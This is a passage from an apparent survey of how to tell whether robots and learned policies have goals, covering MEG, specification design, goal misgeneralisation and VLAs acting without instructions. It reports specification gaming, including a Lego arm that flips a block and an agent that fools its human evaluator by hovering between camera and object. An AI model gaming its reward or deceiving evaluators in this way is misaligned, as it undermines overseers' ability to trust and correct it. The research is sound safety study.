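They also ran small tests in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The system has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off, and at each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes it one extra square up. As they made the policy more random, its score fell towards zero. In a second test, they enlarged the target area from one square to four and used the best policy for each size. The score for the official goal fell as the task got easier, since more policies would have succeeded. When the algorithm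 could choose the goal that fitted best, the score stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest target squares, as if it had a narrower goal.

MEG and the agent-device comparison can give different results, because MEG compares behaviour with chance rather than with a mechanical rule. The perfect mouse could be following a two-line reflex, "cheese on the left, go left; cheese on the right, go right", and would still get the top score. A high MEG score therefore shows that behaviour is well aimed at an outcome, but not whether a reactive rule produces it. Computing the score also requires running different policies in the same surroundings, so nobody could calculate it from a record of a single exit such as Gaak's.

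### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that the measure used by Orseau and colleagues looks only at what a system does, so it may count the rock as an agent. They add that a single choice between two options is too short for one description to compress it better than another.

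*Discovering Agents* gives the example of a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the change will switch. Moving the cheese to the left instead should have the same effect.

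Further changes show what the mouse's goal is. If the experimenters break the link between its position and the cheese, so that it gets fed at random, it should stop adjusting its behaviour to how slippery the ice is, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. It should still respond to changes in where the cheese is when nothing else depends on the cheese, which shows that it pursues the cheese for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that identifies decisions and goals from experimental data. They prove that it gives the right answer under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change.

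By this test an installed thermostat is not an agent. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching the cooler on in a cold room and make the room colder. If the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same distinction to machine learning. Training adapts a policy to the effects of its actions, but the policy is generally fixed once training stops. The training process is therefore an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, even if it looks purposeful. A policy with a memory might be an exception if it can detect during a run that its actions have new effects.

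A robot's route planner may adapt to some changes in the effects of its actions but not others. If someone locks a door, the planner adapts once its map shows the door closed. If a technician swaps the motor cables so that "turn left" turns the robot right, a planner with a fixed model of its own wheels will drive into a wall and keep trying. The robot still has a goal stored in memory but does not adapt. Kenton and colleagues require the system to be aware of the change, so how much a test result shows depends on how well the robot can detect the change.

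### Separating wants from competence

A developer who concludes from any of these measures that a robot "has goal G" relies on an argument with at least three premises:

1. A robot's behaviour shows what it is after, separately from how good it is at getting it.
2. G is precise enough for a test to tell it from similar goals.
3. The answer is a fact about the robot and does not depend on choices the observer makes.

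Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a system's behaviour does not separate what it wants from how competently it acts. The paper concerns human preferences, but the proof applies to any policy. It describes a system as a reward function R, which specifies what the system wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, so that p(R) = π, the system's policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, for instance one that produces π whatever the reward.

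Suppose a robot leaves every pen that has a gap. It may want to be outside and be good at getting there, or it may want to stay inside and always choose the worst move for doing so. It may also want each movement for its own sake, or want nothing and have a controller that produces these movements. All four explanations fit its behaviour perfectly, and watching it in a thousand more pens would not rule any of them out, because even complete knowledge of its policy would not distinguish them.

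Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reliably identify its goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to generate the agent's policy, π, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. An explanation in which the agent wants nothing and its planner outputs π adds only a few instructions to that minimum. They argue that a sensible account of human wants and biases would be much longer. Simplicity also cannot distinguish the sensible account from one that reverses both the reward and the planner, because the reversal adds only two minus signs.

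Yet simplicity did separate the wall-following triangle from the balloon-seeking one, because Orseau and colleagues allowed only devices that remember one move and see one cell. They acknowledge that if every computable device is allowed, a device can contain a program that imitates an agent, with only a fixed amount of extra complexity, and they suggest penalising long computations. Engineers can justify a limit better than observers of people can, because they know how much memory and processing power a robot has. Saying that a robot "wants nothing" is also equivalent to describing it as a device. A simplicity prior can therefore help to decide between agent and device if it is based on what the hardware can run, but it cannot decide whether an agent wants to be out or to stay in.

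Evidence about capabilities helps with that choice. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method that Everitt and colleagues (2025) designed for language models. It first measures what a system can do, then how fully it uses those abilities on a given task. If a robot reliably finds short routes and avoids closed doors when delivering parcels, it is unlikely to be leaving its pen merely because it can't stay in. This inference assumes that competence carries over from one task to another. Armstrong and Mindermann say that assumptions of this kind about the planner are unavoidable.

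Engineers can also test for a goal by changing the robot's competence. If they fit a better sensor, a robot whose goal is to be outside should get out more often, and one whose goal is to stay inside but that gets out by mistake should get out less often. The test would fail only for a planner that skilfully picked the worst option, since better sensors would make it perform worse. Such a planner is logically possible, but training and artificial evolution both reward success, so there is little reason to expect one in a robot. In practice, the first premise holds if we add an assumption about competence, which for robots is usually modest and partly testable.

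### Missing cheese and neighbouring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern what the goal is. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none. No route is better than any other, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that wanders at random. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so its direction again doesn't show whether it has a goal. MEG is zero in the first example, but they point out that zero is also the highest possible score there, so the score can't distinguish a mouse that has no goal from one that has no opportunity to pursue it.

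MacDermott and colleagues largely concede this. They describe MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and add that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The remedy is to test the system where having the goal would change its behaviour, in this case by putting cheese in the grid. Similarly, a robot in a sealed room gives no evidence about whether it would leave if it could. The objection only works against someone who takes the robot's staying there as proof that it doesn't want to leave.

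It is harder to tell how broad or narrow a goal is. A mouse that heads for the cheese may be after this piece, any piece, or relief from hunger. It may want cheese now or later, or may only be looking for something yellow. Adding a condition to the description of a goal gives a slightly different goal, and past behaviour may fit both equally well. The goal of a robot that drives into a car park might be open space, daylight, warm engines or distance from people. The CliffWorld result is a small example, in which a policy trained for a four-square target fitted a narrower goal very well.

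An intervention can separate any two of these goals that would lead to different actions in some situation. A yellow sponge beside a white cheese separates "cheese" from "yellow", and a cold car park separates "engines" from "open space". No series of tests can rule out every refinement of a goal, but the same is true of scientific hypotheses, and most refinements don't matter to anybody. A safety engineer has to know whether the robot will go towards people, but may never need to know whether it prefers red cars. The second premise therefore holds for a goal stated against named alternatives, but not for an unqualified claim such as "it wants cheese".

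Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure. They argue that it indicates how well a formal model fits a system, and that the available models handle little beyond toy examples. With two mice that react to each other, the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying behaviour in realistic simulations instead, but accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions.

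### The choice of frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a machine counts as having a goal depends on the observer. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these conditions can only be judged after the observer has made some independent choice, and that together these choices form a reference frame.

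The boundary between a person and a stick in her hand depends on what she is doing with it. Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the causal model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own test. Any behaviour fits some goal, so one can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as wanting 20°, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. It is also unclear what counts as adaptation. A fixed policy looks adaptive because it responds differently to different inputs, but its response to any given input never changes, which suggests that it isn't adapting.

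Whether a real robot counts as having a goal can depend on where an observer draws the boundary of the system. Suppose a hospital robot only follows waypoints that a central server sends it. The robot's body alone is a reactive device, but the body and server together are a planner with a destination. Both descriptions are correct for the system they cover, but an investigator who examined only the body would miss a planning error on the server that caused a wrong turn.

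A quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be measurable. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track, and two people who state their frames will agree on both figures. Whether a machine has a goal can be measured in the same way, provided that the observer fixes the frame before seeing the result. Some frames also predict behaviour better than others, which Abel and colleagues, following Dennett, mention as one possible way to choose between them. If a thermostat's goal is to keep the room at the temperature on its dial, it should respond when the dial is turned to 22°, and a broken one will not. Saying that a rock wants to roll downhill predicts nothing that gravity does not already predict.

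Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof to later work. They still argue persuasively that nobody can attribute a goal without first making some choices. The third premise is false as stated, but a weaker version holds, in which the observer chooses the question and the robot's behaviour determines the answer.

### What a testable goal claim contains

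A claim that a robot has a goal is testable only if it specifies the goal, the situations in which the robot pursues it, and how well the robot does so. The goal must be an outcome that other people could check, and the claim must also state which rival outcomes it excludes and what counts as part of the system that has the goal. For example, "This robot, without its server, tries to be outside the pen" excludes the possibility that the robot is only trying to stay near a wall. If the robot followed a wall back into the pen, that would refute the claim.

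Stating the range of conditions in which a system pursues an outcome settles much of the dispute over whether thermostats have goals. A thermostat keeps a room near 20° through cold nights and open windows, but only while the heater works. A person who wanted to be warm would keep trying after the heater broke, by lighting a fire or putting on a coat. Anyone who says that both have the goal of warmth should also say in what conditions each pursues it, because warnings about a robot's goal are mostly about situations that nobody has tried yet. The range must also include situations where a system following a reactive rule would act differently from one pursuing a goal. Otherwise, the evidence will fit both explanations.

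Competence has to be stated as a success rate higher than the rival explanations predict. In the invented pen, predicting that an exit-seeking robot would get out nine times out of ten would not distinguish it from a robot turning at random. If no rate is stated, a defender of the claim can excuse each failure as clumsiness, which leaves the robot's goals as unconstrained as they are in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The commenter who was sure that Gaak wanted to break out gave neither a range nor a rate, so nothing the robot did next could have refuted the claim.

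## Missing rules, exploited rewards and wrongly learned goals

To find out why a robot went off task, an engineer has to compare what it did with what its designers wanted and with what they wrote or trained for. Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues named these three things in the September 2018 post that opened DeepMind's safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The ideal specification is what the designers have in mind, the design specification is what they use to build the system, and the revealed specification is what best describes the system's actual behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, summarise them as wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

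Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally, it moves the mug to the right place within a certain time, without breaking anything. The design specification might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is how the robot handles mugs in use.

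A robot can follow its design perfectly and still do something nobody wanted if the design differs from the ideal. When the robot's behaviour differs from the design, the cause lies in the training, the program or the hardware, and the design itself may be fine. Neither problem is new, and in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Alexander (2018) points out that such mismatches also occur outside machine learning, and even outside software.

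*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds a similar comparison into a set of small test worlds. The agent receives a reward, while a performance function hidden from the agent measures what the designers want. A failure is a specification problem if the reward and performance functions differ, and a robustness problem if they agree. Real robots have no such performance function, so an investigator has to ask the designers what they wanted, and an accident has often changed their view of that by then.

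### Omitted constraints and exploited rewards

The formula suggested for the mug robot has no penalty for breaking the mug. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per second, 50 for putting the mug in the wrong place and 10 for each object it passes too closely (all the numbers here are invented). If it carries the mug gently, it takes 12 seconds and scores −12. If it swings the mug across and puts it down so hard that it cracks, it takes 7 seconds and scores −7. Training therefore favours the faster method, even though the robot never had the goal of breaking mugs. With a penalty of 100 for breakage, the faster method would score −107, and training would favour the gentle one.

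If Gaak left because its rule did not cover the gap, its designers had also omitted a constraint. They wanted it to stay in the paddock, but nothing in the design addressed that.

Specification gaming also starts from a gap between ideal and design, but the robot doesn't do the task at all. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Flipping the block is much easier than stacking it and, if the blocks are equally tall, raises the bottom face to the same height.

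Krakovna and colleagues note that a better learning algorithm can make this worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. They suggest a fuller specification for the Lego task, in which the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Asking people to judge the result does not always help. In a simulated grasping task, an agent learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluator.

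Krakovna and colleagues also concede that there is no objective way to separate gaming from a welcome surprise, such as the Go program AlphaGo's unexpected move 37 against Lee Sedol. Both are solutions that nobody foresaw, and they differ only in whether they fit what the designers wanted.

### The coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the trained system competently pursues something else. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin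 in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The researchers then made the end wall passable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Another part of the system, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the agent had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall instead of the coin.

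Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere, and there must be a proxy, a substitute goal that correlates with the reward in training but not in the new setting. They expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the real goal or gives more frequent feedback. Agents missed the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to find them anywhere in new levels.

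It is less clear whether the coin had any effect on the original agent's behaviour, but any effect was weak. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, and their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that baseline implies. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, making the coin invisible hardly changed the score. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), says a standard agent's slight advantage could plausibly come from avoiding monsters and lava.

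Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when a system in a new setting has the abilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They count an ability as present if a little further tuning would bring it out, and call this definition provisional. They do not require the system to represent a goal internally, a position close to Dennett's.

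Langosco and colleagues instead use Orseau and colleagues' method of comparing agent and device descriptions of behaviour. They count a policy as misgeneralising its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and the agent description fits its behaviour better than the device description. They tested this on constructed paths in a 20 × 20 grid, where a lower score means a better fit. A path to the goal's old position scored 14.1 under the agent description and 30 under the device description. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route scored 72 under the agent description and 69 under the device description.

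They did not run this calculation on the CoinRun agent, and "move right" is probably not a goal in the strict sense, since it is a direction, not an outcome. A reactive rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way" would also take the agent through the wall. Their maze experiment is better evidence of a goal. The agent had always found its cheese in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, it still went to that corner, through mazes it had never seen and by a different route each time.

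These are early results from games. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were designed to produce the failure, so they provide little evidence of how common it is.

### Robot arms that reach for the old place

More recent experiments found a similar failure in vision-language-action models (VLAs), learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on simulated arms. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, left the instruction unchanged and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five models almost always closed it where the requested object had stood in training, although the other object was now there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

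Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside π0.5. The instruction can affect the arm's movements directly or through the image, where the model connects the object's name with what the camera sees. They blocked these pathways one at a time and used a stricter count, by which the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the image pathway reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct pathway raised it to 64. When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct pathway made almost no difference, and the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 runs.

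In training, both pathways led to the same spot, so nothing forced the model to rely on one more than the other. The network tends to move towards both the object and the place where the object used to be, and the second tendency is usually stronger. It would therefore be misleading to say that π0.5 has the single wrong goal of reaching the old place.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model, Being-H0.5, with a bias towards the upper position. It succeeded every time when told to take the top object, and 95% of the time when told to take the red object and that object was on top. It did badly when told to take the bottom object or the blue one, and often grasped the upper object instead. All the objects and locations had appeared in training, so the model had already learned the movements it needed.

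### Subgoals that a planner derives

A planner can send a robot off task even when there is no error in the robot's reward or training. Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver a parcel to a ward with 15% of its battery left. The trip needs 20%, but reaching a charger in the visitors' lobby needs only 5%. The planner predicts that the robot will be stranded in a corridor if it goes straight to the ward, so the robot drives away from the ward and into the lobby. The planner derived this subgoal from the delivery, although nobody had given the robot the lobby as a destination.

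Going to the lobby to charge is good planning if the hospital doesn't mind robots there. Otherwise, there is a gap between the ideal and design specifications, because the objective counts deliveries but not where the robot goes on the way. If the battery were charged beforehand, the robot would drive straight to the ward, which would show that it went to the lobby only to charge.

Training can also teach an agent a subgoal that it may keep pursuing after it stops being useful. In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, an agent collects keys to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A planner working from the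 actual reward would have stopped once it had a key for every chest. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had learned to collect keys whether or not they helped.

Planners also make mistakes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It is hard to tell whether such an agent has chosen a bad target or pursued a good one badly, because judging a target requires an accurate estimate of one's own abilities. The hospital robot might have a sound goal and sound reasoning but still set off for a charger that somebody removed months earlier, because its map is out of date.

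### Malfunction and incompetence

A malfunction, such as a dead sensor, also makes a robot behave differently from its design, but neither the designers' intentions nor the design is at fault. An incompetent policy runs exactly as trained on working hardware but cannot handle the situation.

Shah and colleagues show the difference between incompetence and a wrong goal with one agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its own rewards. A stuck agent usually scores about 0 or 1, but this one scored far below zero because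 it was good at following.

Researchers do not always distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study of goal misgeneralisation in which an agent trained with its goal always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. When either moved, the agent got stuck. By the definition of Shah and colleagues, this looks more like incompetence, unless the agent got stuck while heading for the old corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) more carefully checks that agents perform well on levels where the intended goal and the proxy agree, and measures how well they achieve the proxy on levels where the two conflict. An agent that does well on both is capable but pursues the proxy instead of the intended goal.

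In the table, "score" means the score under the design specification, which an investigator can often calculate from a recording. Langosco and colleagues point out that a robot exploiting a faulty reward scores well, while one that has misgeneralised its goal scores badly.

| Cause | Where the mismatch lies | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted constraint | Ideal and design | Does the task, with harm that the score leaves out |
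| Specification gaming | Ideal and design | High score, but the task is not done |
| Unwanted subgoal of a planner | Ideal and design | Disappears when the assigned goal no longer needs it |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Design and behaviour | Low score, but skilled pursuit of another outcome |
| Incompetence | Design and behaviour | Low score and no coherent outcome |
| Malfunction | Design and behaviour | Disappears when somebody repairs the faulty part |

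### A gap in training or an emergent goal?

The table puts goal misgeneralisation between design and behaviour, but this placement depends on what counts as part of the design. In every level of the original CoinRun training, going right also led to the coin. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. On that view, the specification had a gap, because no level put the coin anywhere else. Shah and colleagues treat the scoring function as the design, and it had no gap, since the coin was worth 10 points wherever it stood. They still call the feedback underspecified, because several goals fitted it equally well.

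*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a formal version of the argument for a gap. Suppose an intended and an unintended goal make exactly the same policies optimal in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is very bad for the intended one. Suppose also that training guarantees only a capable agent that does as well as possible in the training situations. An agent that capably pursues the unintended goal meets that requirement, so training may produce one. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. In CoinRun, training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere largely fixed the problem without any change to the reward, which also supports the argument for a gap.

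However, knowing that there was a gap is not enough to predict what the agent will do in it. An agent that had never seen a coin in the middle of a level might have stopped, wandered about or picked it up. To predict that the maze agent would find its way to the top right corner of an unfamiliar maze, we need to know what it had learned to pursue. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls studies of this kind the most direct evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". "Spontaneous" is too strong, because the proxy led to the reward every time in training. But the goal can be called emergent, because nobody had assigned the corner as a goal and the agent pursued it in varied circumstances.

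The gap is only part of the cause. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. They then combined the instruction for one task with the camera position of the other. Some models did the task that matched the camera position instead of the instruction. SmolVLA never did, although it is much smaller than some of the others. It generally did worse when the researchers replaced its vision-language component, and one replacement made it especially prone to follow the camera position. All the models had the same gap in their training data, so the differences must come from the models and their earlier training.

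An agent can also learn the wrong priority when its training contains the information needed to learn the right one. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it and could pick up shields to protect itself. Agents trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In longer tests, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though they had earned points for apples in training and never for shields. Agents trained in 100-step episodes, which included situations without monsters, did not have this problem. The short episodes contained evidence against hoarding shields, but too little to change what the agents learned.

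Both explanations are therefore true when training rarely or never separates two outcomes and the robot then pursues the unwanted one in varied new situations, as the maze agent did. The gap in the specification explains how a policy with the wrong goal could pass its training, and the goal explains where the robot goes afterwards. If a robot leaves an open pen by turning at random, only the gap is present. The reverse case would be a policy that still pursued the wrong outcome after many training examples had separated it from the right one. Langosco and colleagues found a partial example when they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

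Sometimes designers have not decided what they want an agent to do in a particular situation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines. If the designers had wanted yellow things, the agent generalised correctly, and if they had never thought about it, there is no ideal specification for its choice to depart from.

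## What learned robot controllers do when given no task

Designers can easily foresee that a robot will sometimes have no usable instruction, but they seldom train for it. Its speech recogniser may miss a sentence or pick up a remark from a nearby conversation. Most people would want the robot to wait, but the usual training for a vision-language-action model contains no examples of waiting. In recent simulations, robot arms without an instruction started moving and often completed a task that nobody had requested.

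### How a VLA learns from demonstrations

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes the training of one such model. The developers took a model that could already answer questions about images and trained it further on 970,000 recordings of robots at work. Each training example pairs a camera image and a written instruction with the movement the robot made at that moment. Seven numbers describe the movement, and the developers divided the usual range of each into 256 equal intervals. Each movement becomes a string of seven symbols, which the language model inside the VLA can predict the same way it predicts words.

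If o is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated movement, training by demonstration minimises

loss = −Σ log π(a | o, ℓ)

over all the examples. An example adds 0.69 to the loss if the policy gives the demonstrated movement a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if it gives it 0.9. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls this method behaviour cloning and warns that a low loss does not guarantee success on a running robot.

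The formula has no term for whether the robot should be moving at all. The policy returns a movement for every input, and it can learn to return "stay still" only from examples in which a robot stays still.

### Why the demonstrations contain no waiting

The training data lack examples of a robot staying still because it has no task, according to Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. A demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the robot has finished the task. Some developers also delete the steps in which the robot does not move. In the data that remain, every instruction names a task and every image is paired with a movement.

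Developers delete motionless steps from training data partly to keep robots from stalling. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) found idling in 84.9% of the failed episodes of a policy trained on unfiltered demonstrations. The robot typically got stuck at a point that needed precision, making small, repetitive movements. Removing small movements from the data and letting the robot act for longer before it computes its next movements can prevent these pauses, but can also make the policy worse at its tasks.

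Keeping the motionless steps would probably not have taught the robot to wait for an instruction either. GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π₀ in the Wild*, an informal evaluation at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an arm that was told to open a drawer, took hold of the handle and froze. The lab attributes this to the training data, in which most images of a hand on a handle come from moments when nothing was moving. The policy had learned to stay still when a certain image appeared during a task. To learn to wait, it would have needed examples of staying still when there was no task.

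### When the scene gives the task away

A policy can do well in training while making little use of its instructions. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace this to the way people collect demonstrations, which is usually to repeat one task many times in one scene. If every image of a certain cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, the instruction adds nothing to the image. They express this as a limit on mutual information, a measure of how much two things reveal about each other:

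I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side is the information that instruction and movement share once the scene v is known. It cannot exceed H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the scene. This uncertainty is zero when each scene has only one task, and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, when the same scene has ten equally common tasks. In the ten-task case, a policy cannot do well without using the instruction.

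Lian and colleagues trained a robot policy on images alone, without instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a policy that also received instructions. The second policy could therefore have done almost as well without its instructions, though this doesn't prove that it ignored them. They repeated the test on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the three parts where each scene has one task, the image-only policy succeeded between 86.0% and 99.6% of the time. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, and its success rate fell to 9.8%, about what a policy would score by completing one of the ten without knowing which was wanted.

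In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took policies trained with instructions and tested them without any. Averaged over the four parts of LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, still succeeded 69.1% of the time and π0.5 51.7%. An older model, π0, succeeded only 18.5% of the time, so dependence on the scene varies a good deal between models.

The same researchers built LIBERO-CF, a set of tests that gives the robot feasible new instructions in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction in 0.4% of runs and completed the scene's old training task in 78.6%. When the researchers removed the object used in the old task from one group of scenes, average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%. In 50 runs with the object present and no instruction, π0.5's grasps still centred on it.

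### Six policies in one simulated kitchen

The usual score for a robot policy is the share of runs in which it completes the designated task. When the robot has no instruction, this score can miss most of what it does. A policy that scores 10% may have stood still in the other 90% of runs, tried the task and failed, or done something else. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, therefore checked after each LIBERO-Goal run which of the ten tasks the robot had completed. Given gibberish or an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT turned on the stove or put a bowl on it. π0.5 also defaulted to one task.

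Jang and colleagues used the same check and also tested whether the robot starts at all. The ten tasks in their kitchen include opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and turning on the stove. They tested six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) from five model families. Each checkpoint started from the same 200 arrangements of the objects, with the same random seeds in every condition, so only the instruction varied. A run counted as "no start" if, over 300 steps, the robot completed no task and its gripper touched no object and stayed within 5 cm of its starting point.

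None of the 1,200 runs with an empty instruction met that standard. All six checkpoints moved the robot in every run, and five completed a task in 30.5% to 94.0% of their runs.

| Checkpoint | Success with the proper instruction | Completed any task with no instruction | Task most often completed with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | Bowl on plate (119 of 200 runs) |
| GR00T N1.7, tuned by the researchers | 92.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on rack (52) |
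| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | Bowl on plate (70) |
| GR00T N1.7, official | 96.0% | 43.5% | Bowl on cabinet (45) |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | Bowl on plate (53) |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | Stove turned on (5) |

The GR00T checkpoint that the researchers tuned completed one of the ten tasks in 63.0% of its runs without an instruction. By the usual score, it succeeded in only 6.5% of those runs, which makes it look almost inactive.

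SmolVLA, the exception, also moved. It touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 runs but completed a task in only five. When the instruction was "do something", it touched nothing in 153 runs, but the arm moved in all of those, typically getting about 42 cm from its starting point. SmolVLA was also the weakest of the six with proper instructions. It may need language to settle on a task, or it may be worse at completing tasks in general, and Jang and colleagues say their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

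### What an instruction changes

Jang and colleagues ran two further tests on the GR00T checkpoints only. In the first, they gave the robot the instruction for one task in a starting arrangement that LIBERO supplies for another. The tuned checkpoint completed the requested task in 92% of runs and the official one in 96%, almost the same as with the original instructions. With no instruction, they completed those tasks from the same arrangements in only 3% and 5% of runs. So in this kitchen the instruction determines which task the robot does.

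The second test used instructions that no robot could carry out in that kitchen, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither checkpoint held still in any of its 200 runs. The robot completed one of the ten ordinary tasks instead in 61% of runs with the tuned checkpoint and 73% with the official one. When the instruction mentioned something that was not in the kitchen, such as a refrigerator door, the tuned checkpoint again never held still, and it completed an unrequested task in 63.5% of runs. The instruction affected which task the robot did, but not whether it started.

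An instruction doesn't always determine which task a controller performs. Xie and Alanwar also swapped instructions in LIBERO-Object, where the arrangement of objects reveals the task. OpenVLA-OFT followed the swapped instruction in at most 1% of runs and did the scene's usual task in at least 97%. π0.5 followed the swapped instruction in 28% of runs, did the usual task in 30% and completed neither in 42%. The GR00T checkpoints followed swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal probably because their training there required them to use the instruction.

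### Attempts to make the robot wait

The obvious safeguard is to block the motors whenever there is no instruction. Jang and colleagues calculated its effect from their existing runs. It would stop every run with an empty instruction, but none with "do something" or the meaningless string "xxx". π0.5 completed a task in 180 of 200 runs with "do something" and 173 of 200 with "xxx". The check would also have to come before any step that fills in missing instructions. One software library replaces an empty GR00T instruction with "Perform the task", so a check placed after that step would let the robot move.

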